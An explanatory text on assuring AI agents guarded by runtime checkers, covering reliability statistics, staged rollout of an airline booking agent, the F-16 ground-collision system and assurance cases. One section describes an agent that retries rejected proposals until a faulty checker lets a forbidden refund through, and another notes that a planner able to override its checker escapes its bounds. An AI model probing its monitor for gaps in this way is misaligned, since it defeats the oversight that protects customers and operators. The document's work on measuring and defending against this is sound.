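Assessors never know p and q exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. For instance, if a planner fails unexpectedly in tests, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the checker's requirements too.

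Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, found that an assessor can "multiply the claims and add the doubts" however the doubts are connected. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that q is below 1 in 10,000 can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

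Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that p, the planner's probability of failure, is below 1 in 100,000, and 95% confident that q, the probability that the checker is faulty, is below 1 in 100. In the worst case, both beliefs are wrong together, the planner always fails, and the checker is certainly faulty. The assessor has not ruled this out, so the expected failure probability could be as high as 5%. If the assessor is also certain that p is at most 1 in 1,000 and q is at most 1 in 10, the worst case contributes only 5% × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 5 in a million, and the full calculation gives 5.2 in a million. Almost all of the improvement comes from these two upper limits, so they need the strongest evidence.

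When a checker is too complex for anyone to call it perfect, engineers sometimes round both failure rates up, multiply them, and hope that the rounding makes up for any dependence between the failures. In a separate paper, Littlewood and Povyakalo formalize this by asking assessors how confident they are that the dependence is "not worse than independence". Suppose two components each fail on one request in 1,000, and an assessor is 90% confident of this. In the other 10% of cases, both could fail together as often as either fails alone. The worst-case probability that both fail on a request is then 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the simple product.

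### A planner that adapts to its checker

The third step of the derivation assumes that the planner's failures are independent of the checker's faults. An agent that keeps varying a rejected proposal until the checker accepts it breaks this assumption, because the accepted version may have passed only because of a fault in the checker.

Suppose the agent proposes a forbidden refund on one request in 1,000 in ordinary tests. In service, customers press it for refunds and it retries after each rejection. If the checker has a fault, the agent gets a forbidden refund through on 20% of requests. With q at 1%, the system's failure probability is 20% × 1%, or one in 500, instead of the one in 100,000 calculated from the ordinary test rate. The calculation requires the agent's failure rate when the checker is faulty, which tests with a sound checker don't measure. Testers could estimate it by planting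 faults in a copy of the checker and counting how often the agent's forbidden proposals get through.

Part of the guarantee still holds. A perfect checker accepts nothing unsafe whatever the planner does, so the chance of any failure in 100,000 requests remains at most 1%, leaving aside shared mistakes. But if the checker has a fault, the number of failures could rise from about 100 to about 20,000.

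Training can have a similar effect. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the car less safe overall while making the controller's own behaviour safer.

Training can reduce the number of unsafe actions a planner proposes but increase the number that take effect. In a hypothetical example, a planner makes 100 unsafe proposals in a month before training, and the checker stops 99. Training removes most of the errors that the checker used to catch, leaving 10 unsafe proposals a month, of which the checker stops 5. Five unsafe actions now take effect each month instead of one. An engineer who assumed that the checker still missed 1% would have predicted one in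 ten months. Engineers therefore have to measure the planner and the checker together after each update.

### What a run without failures shows

If a system fails on each request with probability p, it gets through n independent requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the probability of at least one failure would have been more than 95%. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the upper limit at 95% confidence.

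He and colleagues recorded no violations when they ran SOTERIA on 207 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, the upper limit on the violation rate is 1.4% per task, or about 1,400 violations in 100,000 tasks. They ran each task with four models, and counting all 828 runs separately would lower the limit to 0.36%.

The lower figure is not justified because the runs are not independent. All four models faced the same tasks and rules. If the rules miss a situation that none of the 207 tasks contains, running more models on those tasks is unlikely to reveal the gap. The final rules also include corrections the researchers made while auditing these results.

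The 1.4% limit is too favorable to SOTERIA because it combines tasks from three test sets with separate specifications. The airline specification was tested on only 50 tasks, which gives a limit of 5.8%. Littlewood and Rushby require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, and a reliable way to tell whether each result was correct. The airline tasks were not drawn at random from a real airline's work. He et al. also scored SOTERIA by its own rules, so these percentages limit only how often it fails to apply those rules.

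The limit also depends on what counts as one test. For a reactor, Zhao and colleagues count the whole course of events from the first departure from safe operation to the shutdown as one demand, because the control program's cycles within it are not independent. Similarly, a car that checks its plan 50 times while approaching an obstacle has faced one demand. After 100 approaches without a failure, the limit is 3%. Counting all 5,000 checks as separate tests would wrongly give 0.06%.

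### Rates too low to test

The number of tests grows in proportion to the claim:

| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Tests without a failure | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000. A program that only compares database fields can be tested far more than once a minute, but 300,000 realistic requests with known correct answers are hard to find.

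Aviation requires much lower rates. Littlewood and Rushby explain where the usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten possible catastrophic failures each, each of these 100 failures must be rarer than once in a billion hours to keep the expected total over the fleet's lifetime to no more than one.

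Engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure to show a failure rate this low, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that statistical testing can't establish such rates for life-critical software. They also argued that combining several separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because experiments can't confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

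The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the software had a major update during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count.

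Using the product p × q can avoid this problem. Testing only has to establish p, the planner's error rate, at say 1 in 1,000, and the rest of the claim comes from evidence that the checker has no faults. However, that evidence is mostly proofs and reviews, and using it to estimate q takes judgement.

### Adding what assessors already believe

Bayesian inference combines test results with an earlier belief, called a prior, but assessors can seldom describe their beliefs in full. They may be 90% confident that a checker is perfect but have no idea how often it would fail if it were not. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs they can defend and makes worst-case assumptions about everything else.

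If a checker that has passed 3,000 realistic tests had a high failure rate, it would probably have failed already, while a tiny failure rate would do little harm. The worst case is a failure rate in between, about 1 in 3,000, which would still give the checker about a 35% chance of passing every test. If we were 90% confident before testing that the checker was perfect, the probability that it has a fault is now about 4%, so the chance that it fails on the next request is at most 4% × 1/3,000, or about 1 in 76,000. If we were only 50% confident, a similar calculation gives about 1 in 11,000. The result therefore differs sevenfold depending on this prior confidence, which is the easiest part of the calculation to dispute.

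Zhao and colleagues found that the method can also be too cautious. In an earlier study, even an unlimited number of successful tests did not raise the worst-case confidence in perfection, because a checker with an extremely low failure rate would pass them too. They therefore defined a "quasi-perfect" program as one that fails so rarely that its difference from a perfect program has no practical importance. For example, a reactor's protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years has a 99% chance of never failing if its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 demands.

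In one of their examples, a program counts as quasi-perfect if it fails at most once in a million demands. The table gives upper limits, at 90% confidence, on the probability that it falls short of this:

| Tests without a failure | Starting from at least 22% confidence in perfection | Starting from at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

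With a weak prior, 100,000 tests are almost useless, because they can't distinguish a perfect program from one that fails slightly more than once in a million demands. A strong prior makes the first 1,000 tests much more useful. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* suggests the operating record of earlier, similar systems as one source for such a prior.

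Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, warns that cautious assumptions can stop being cautious once failures occur. The bound p × q assumes that an imperfect checker misses every unsafe proposal. If assessors use that assumption in a Bayesian calculation and the checker then catches a single unsafe proposal, they will calculate that the checker is certainly perfect, even though a checker with one rare fault would also catch nearly all unsafe proposals. Assessors can use the assumption to calculate a bound in advance, but they shouldn't use it to update their confidence in the checker when it catches unsafe proposals.

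Popov also recommends recording the planner's and the checker's results separately. If assessors record only whether the whole system failed, they could miss a test in which the checker would have accepted a forbidden refund but the planner happened not to propose one. After one such failure, the probability that the checker is perfect is zero, so Littlewood and Rushby say that a checker that fails during its final assessment needs to be completely replaced.

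## Gathering evidence from deployment

Test results predict how a system will perform in service only if the tests resemble the real work. An airline can test on real work without exposing customers to an unproven system by increasing the system's authority in stages. It first replays recorded cases, then runs the checker without letting it block anything, plants faults in a test environment, gives the agent limited authority, and finally widens the release.

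### What to record

All five stages need a record of every proposal, including those the checker accepts. Each entry should contain the call and its arguments, the facts the checker looked up and their age, the verdict and the rule that determined it, and the versions of the model, tools, rules and checker. If an employee overrides a verdict, the entry should include the reason. The airline also has to add what happened to the booking afterwards, because it learns of some harms only weeks later, when a customer complains or an accountant finds a wrong refund.

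The record should also include the exposure, the number of requests of each type that the system handled. Without it, nobody can tell whether three wrong refunds occurred in 1,000 requests or a million. Near misses are worth recording because they are usually more common than harms. For example, the checker might accept a forbidden cancellation that the booking system happens to refuse, or a car might stop with only a few centimetres to spare.

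### Five stages of a trial

The stopping rules in this table are examples. The airline should set its own before the trial begins, because a team that looks at the results every day and ends a stage after the first good week will overestimate the system.

| Stage | Signs of failure | Example of a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded cases | The checker accepts a cancellation that staff correctly refused, or rejects many that they correctly allowed | Stop after one wrong acceptance, correct the rule and test it on new cases |
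| Verdicts without blocking | Reviewers disagree with verdicts, or verdicts arrive late or not at all | Stay at this stage while false rejections exceed 0.5% of proposals |
| Planted faults | A planted violation gets through, or a fallback leaves a booking half changed | Stop after one planted violation gets through |
| Limited authority | Wrong refunds, more overrides or long queues for staff | Suspend the agent after one confirmed forbidden action |
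| Wider release | Harms, near misses or rejections become more frequent than in the previous stage | Return to the previous stage |

After any correction, the airline has to restart its count of requests without a failure, because the earlier requests tested a different checker.

Replay is easy to run, but the airline has to reconstruct the data as it was when each request arrived. Suppose a passenger flew on Monday morning and asked to cancel at noon, but the boarding status didn't reach the database until that evening. If the replay uses today's database, the checker will reject the cancellation because the flight has been flown, although it would have accepted the request at noon. Replay also can't show how an agent responds to a rejection, because the recorded conversation continues as if the request had not been rejected.

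In the second stage, often called shadow mode, the checker receives live requests but only records its verdicts. Staff still have to approve the agent's actions, since nothing else protects the customers. If the checker would have rejected 150 of 10,000 proposals and reviewers find that 30 of the 150 were safe, false rejections make up 0.3% of proposals. This stage also reveals practical problems such as missing fields and slow lookups. It can't show whether the agent would respond to a rejection by searching for gaps in the checker, because the agent never receives one.

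Real violations may be too rare to test the checker. If the agent proposes something forbidden once in 1,000 requests, 10,000 requests will contain only about ten violations. In the third stage, testers therefore plant many violations in a copy of the booking system. They should also delay the boarding records, cut the database connection and crash the checker to check whether the fallback works. The testers need many kinds of fault, because a thousand variations of the same fault reveal little more than one, but they can plant only the kinds that someone has thought of.

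Limited authority caps the loss from a mistake. If the agent handles 200 requests a day and can give each customer at most $50, the airline can lose at most $10,000 a day in payments, provided the cap covers vouchers as well as refunds. A human override is another kind of limit. In June 2026, testers at Eglin Air Force Base were flying modified F-16s that an AI agent can pilot. The Debrief reports that a human pilot on board can switch between the agent and the ordinary controls "with the flip of a switch".

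If staff override 40% of the checker's rejections, they may be correcting a bad rule, or they may have stopped reading the requests. The airline can find out which by having someone else review a random sample of overrides.

During the wider release, the airline should randomly assign requests to the agent or to staff so that it can compare the two. It also has to expand its support team, because if the agent hands over 5% of its requests, staff will receive ten a day when it handles 200 and 5,000 a day when it handles 100,000.

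### Blocked actions and prevented harm

Companies can easily count the actions a checker blocks, and the number sounds impressive. It can be far higher than the number of harms the checker prevents, as this invented month shows:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 1,000 |
| Retries of a proposal the checker had already blocked | −400 |
| False rejections | −150 |
| Violations that would have done no harm, such as skipping an identity check on a genuine customer | −250 |
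| Violations the booking system would have refused anyway | −120 |
| Losses the agent then caused by another route, such as a voucher | −20 |
| Harms the false rejections caused | −5 |
| Net harms prevented | 55 |

The trend in blocked calls can also be misleading. If they fall from 1,000 a month to 200, the agent may have improved, or a change to the database may have stopped a rule from ever applying. Operators can tell these apart by planting a few known violations in a test account every day, because a working checker will still block all of them.

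Reviewers can estimate the harm prevented by taking a random sample of blocked calls and working out what each would have done. These judgements are uncertain, so the airline should also compare the total harm per 10,000 requests handled by the agent with the same figure for staff, who handle the other requests. This comparison includes harms that no rule covers, which a log of blocked calls leaves out. However, it measures the agent and checker together, so it doesn't isolate the checker's contribution.

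### Finding false acceptances

The airline has to look for false acceptances among the calls that went through, since the log of blocked calls contains none. If reviewers examine a random sample of 3,000 out of 100,000 accepted calls and find no false acceptances, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or fewer than 100 of the 100,000 calls. If they find two, the best estimate for all 100,000 is about 67, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to about 240.

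Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 accepted calls concern bookings shared with another airline. The reviewers examine 1,000 of these and find ten false acceptances, then examine 2,000 of the other 95,000 and find none. They would estimate 50 false acceptances among the shared bookings (1% of 5,000) and none among the rest, for a total of 50. Dividing ten by 3,000 would instead give 333 in 100,000, which is too high because shared bookings make up a third of the sample but only 5% of the accepted calls. Finding no errors in the sample of 2,000 is still consistent with up to about 140 false acceptances among the other 95,000 calls.

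Reviewers also need information that the checker did not have. If they look at the same out-of-date boarding record, they will make the same mistake. They should wait a week and compare each cancellation with the airport's boarding data, the payment records and any complaint. The airline can measure how many errors the reviewers catch by mixing in cases it knows to be wrong. If they catch eight out of ten, the estimate of 50 should rise to about 63.

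### The F-16's ground-collision system

The system that rescued the unconscious student pilot in 2016 has been in service since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and an onboard digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. The pilot can override it.

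The developers deliberately triggered the system in test flights before release. The U.S. Air Force reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights, with no failures, by autumn 2010. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.18% if each recovery counts as an independent test, or about 2.9% if recoveries on the same flight are too similar to count separately. Both limits apply only to the kinds of dive that the testers chose.

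Sources differ slightly on how many pilots and aircraft the system has saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated) reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm gave the company's figures as a minimum when she announced a contract to equip Israel's F-16s with the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

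The manufacturer's count is probably out of date. The U.S. Air Force had reported four rescues by May 2016, less than two years after the system entered service. A total of 12 aircraft in December 2026 would mean only eight more rescues in the following ten years, although many more aircraft had the system by then. Lockheed Martin's web page also still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as future events.

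The 2016 case is good evidence that the student would have crashed without the automatic recovery. Hobbs and colleagues report that his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, and that the automatic recovery began at the third call. The aircraft had been falling at over 900 feet per second and levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin says that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself. Without help, he would have had only about three seconds left to do this at the earlier rate of descent.

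The counts still aren't enough to calculate a success rate, because neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force Research Laboratory gives the flight hours, the number of unnecessary recoveries, or the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but this is an estimate, not a result from service. Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses. Even at 98%, the system would prevent only about a quarter of aircraft losses.

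Unnecessary recoveries are the system's false rejections, and designers took them seriously from the start. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended on the algorithm being free of them. Pilots who don't trust the system can override it, so frequent unnecessary recoveries would also reduce the number of rescues. Anyone copying the design should therefore record every activation, including those that turn out to be harmless.

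The system did not prevent the loss of a US F-16 in South Korea in May 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) describes the official investigation. Eleven seconds after take-off in thick cloud, the aircraft suffered a partial electrical failure. Within another 30 seconds it lost its inertial navigation, its ground-collision system and part of its main horizon display, without a warning message. The backup display was wrong too. The pilot could not tell which way was up or start an automatic recovery, and he ejected 710 feet above the ground.

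The same electrical fault disabled the checker and deprived the pilot of the information he needed to fly safely. In the bound from the previous section, this fault counts toward C, the term for shared failures. A separate power supply and an independent horizon sensor might have reduced C, but a better pilot or a more reliable algorithm would not have reduced it.

A checker also can't protect aircraft that lack it. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan then asked the US Air Force to speed up installation of the automatic ground collision avoidance system, and that the United States released new flight software for testing in July. These events don't show whether the system would have prevented the crash.

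The record also combines different versions of the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that engineers are still expanding and upgrading it, so a rescue in 2016 is only indirect evidence about software installed ten years later.

### What carries over to AI planners

The 1,670 test recoveries would be useful evidence for an aircraft with an AI pilot, because the system predicts the flight path and performs the recovery the same way whoever is flying. However, an AI pilot might fly upside down at low altitude, which people avoid, so testers would have to provoke recoveries from such positions too.

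The number of rescues carries over less well to AI pilots because it depends on how often human pilots make fatal mistakes. An AI pilot doesn't faint, but other faults may occur far more often. If it headed for the ground 100 times as often as a person does, any situation where recovery fails could come up about 100 times as often.

The override also has to change. A human pilot may have a good reason to fly low and can take responsibility for it. If an AI planner could override its checker, the checker would no longer bound the planner's errors, so the builder has to give the override to a person or remove it.

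Even less of the evidence applies to the airline agent. Terrain rarely changes, but the airline's policy changes with every new ticket type. People may also disagree about whether a refund was fair, while nobody disputes whether an aircraft has hit the ground. And a customer can press the agent to keep trying after a rejection. The airline can still copy the method, which was to choose one narrow hazard, use data that doesn't come from the planner, and provoke more than a thousand interventions before release.

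### How certain is the evidence about software agents?

Research on checkers for software agents has produced no comparable service record. In their review, Dantas and colleagues rated the field's nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine for how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. Each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four weaknesses: flaws in the studies, conflicting results, tests that differ from real use, and too little data. They rated seven claims "Very Low", the lowest level, which means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They rated the other two "Moderate".

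The two claims rated "Moderate" do not concern whether checkers prevent harm. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. The other is that language models write temporal logic with valid syntax over 90% of the time, which says little about whether the formulas mean the right thing. The claims about checkers themselves all received the lowest rating:

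| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Runtime checkers can enforce 100% conformance in narrow domains | Two studies, of Agent-C and AgentSpec |
| A probabilistic monitor can warn of a violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | One study, of ProbGuard |
| Analysing a fixed workflow finds structural faults in under a second | One study with 18 workflows |
| Enforcement reduces the safe success rate | One study, which introduced the verifier tax |

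A rating of "Very Low" does not mean that a claim is false. Agent-C blocked every violation its rules covered, and its logic explains why, but it is uncertain whether the results would be similar for another company's policy, customers and tools. Dantas and colleagues suggest reducing that uncertainty by releasing the code, fixing the model version, repeating each run, reporting confidence intervals, and having several laboratories test the same tasks in realistic environments.

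A single reviewer selected the review's studies, though three authors later screened a repeated search independently and largely agreed. The review also lists the delays caused by Agent-C and ProbGuard as not quantified, although both papers give times. Starting every claim at "High" is generous, since GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". Dantas and colleagues say readers who prefer the stricter start should lower each rating by one level. This would move the two "Moderate" claims to "Low", while the others already have the lowest rating.

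Some checkers run in production, but that alone doesn't show how well they work there. Meta uses LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that includes a detector for malicious prompts and an analysis of generated code. Dantas and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate by 90%, to 1.75%, but they cite results from the AgentDojo benchmark, not Meta's users. Anthropic's test of its classifier included real sessions, but the classifier is a learned model, not a deterministic checker. AWS Greenlight was still in preview in December 2026.

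Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no claim supported by an independently replicated, multi-site study. An airline therefore can't take a failure rate from this literature and has to measure its own. Dantas and colleagues advise anyone who deploys such a system to measure the safe success rate as well as the share of violations blocked, and to require human approval for high-stakes decisions.

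### Standards for runtime checkers

Slagel and colleagues note that both NASA and the standards body ASTM have published guidelines on runtime assurance, which includes Simplex. ASTM's document, F3269, applies to aircraft systems with functions too complex to assure by ordinary means. It covers how to determine the safe limits of such a function, how completely the checker has to cover those limits, and the requirements for the checker and its fallback.

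Standards for autonomous vehicles also require an explicit argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, observe that many older certification schemes require developers to follow prescribed steps in detail. For new technology, regulators and industry increasingly set objectives and let developers choose how to meet them. Bloomfield and colleagues give two examples, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, and the British specification PAS 1881. Both envisage a structured assurance case, in which the developer links a safety claim to its evidence. Standards bodies revise these documents, so the case should state which edition it follows.

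### An assurance case for the airline agent

Bloomfield and colleagues organise an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, evidence is a fact that supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. A claim such as "the agent is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the author has to replace it with a precise one. For the airline, it could be:

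"On the routes and ticket types now in service, fewer than one request in 10,000 ends with the agent cancelling a booking that the policy forbids it to cancel."

An agent that never cancelled anything would satisfy this claim, so the case also needs a claim that sets a minimum safe success rate.

The argument for the first claim divides the possible failures into four kinds. A forbidden cancellation could bypass the checker, or the checker could accept it because a rule is wrong, an input is wrong or the code misapplies the rule. If each kind is rare enough, forbidden cancellations are rare. This step relies on the list being complete, which is what Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim.

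That side claim is false as it stands, because a passenger could board after the checker accepts the cancellation but before the booking system carries it out. Bloomfield and colleagues call such an objection a defeater, and recommend that the case include each defeater and the response to it. The airline could respond by having the booking system repeat the check at the moment of cancellation, then add this step to the argument.

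| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every cancellation passes through the checker | With the checker switched off, every attempt to cancel fails | Someone may have added a tool since the test |
| The rules match the policy | Staff judged sample cases, and the checker passed a replay of last year's requests | The reviewers may all have misread the same clause |
| The inputs are correct when the checker and booking system use them | Reviewers compared a sample with later boarding data | Partner airlines may update their records late |
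| The checker applies the rules correctly | Proofs, and tests against a formal model | The unverified code that reads the reservation may be wrong |

The airline also needs direct evidence for the number in the main claim. If one request in ten ends in a cancellation, reviewers can examine 3,000 randomly chosen cancellations instead of 30,000 requests. If they find no forbidden cancellations, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of cancellations are forbidden, and so that fewer than one request in 10,000 ends in a forbidden cancellation.

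Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish defeaters that contradict a claim from those that only weaken its support. An audit finding that the agent cancelled 40 part-flown bookings among last month's 100,000 requests would contradict the main claim, which allows fewer than ten. If the reviewers relied on the same boarding record as the checker, the claim may still be true, but their error-free sample no longer supports it. The second problem is easier to overlook because every result looks good. Asking someone to write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe, can reveal such problems.

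The strongest doubt about this case is that the sample covers only past requests. A new kind of fraud or a storm that strands thousands of passengers could change the requests within a day. The supporting claims partly address this doubt, because a correct rule with correct inputs also works for unusual requests. But partner airlines may well be slowest to update their records during a storm, which would leave the rule with outdated inputs. The airline should therefore plan to suspend automatic cancellations of shared bookings when updates fall behind.

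There is also no established way to combine these doubts into one number. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic and expect most assessors to judge confidence qualitatively. An airline that reports "95% confidence" should state that the figure covers only the sampling error in the 3,000 reviews.

### When a change reopens the case

The case applies to the versions that the airline tested. Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for changes, with separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that developers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. The airline should decide in advance which evidence each kind of change invalidates:

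| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Proofs of the checker and the review of its rules | Frequency of unsafe proposals, retries after a rejection, safe success rate and sampled cancellations |
| New or altered tool | Proofs of the checker and rules for unaffected tools | The test for bypasses, the tool's contract, the accuracy of its outputs and the fallback |
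| New or altered rule | Proofs of the program that evaluates rules | The policy review, conflicts between rules, replay, planted violations and false rejections |

When the model changes, the airline should return to shadow mode and then limited authority before giving the new model the full workload. If a supplier can replace the model without notice, the airline needs a contract or a setting that fixes the version. Otherwise, its evidence may come from a model that no longer handles its bookings.

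A single confirmed forbidden cancellation, a sudden fall in rejections, or a new ticket type should be enough to reopen the case and start an investigation, even if nobody has changed the system. During the investigation, the airline should reduce the agent's authority to the last stage it passed, or transfer cancellations to staff if the fault could also affect that stage.
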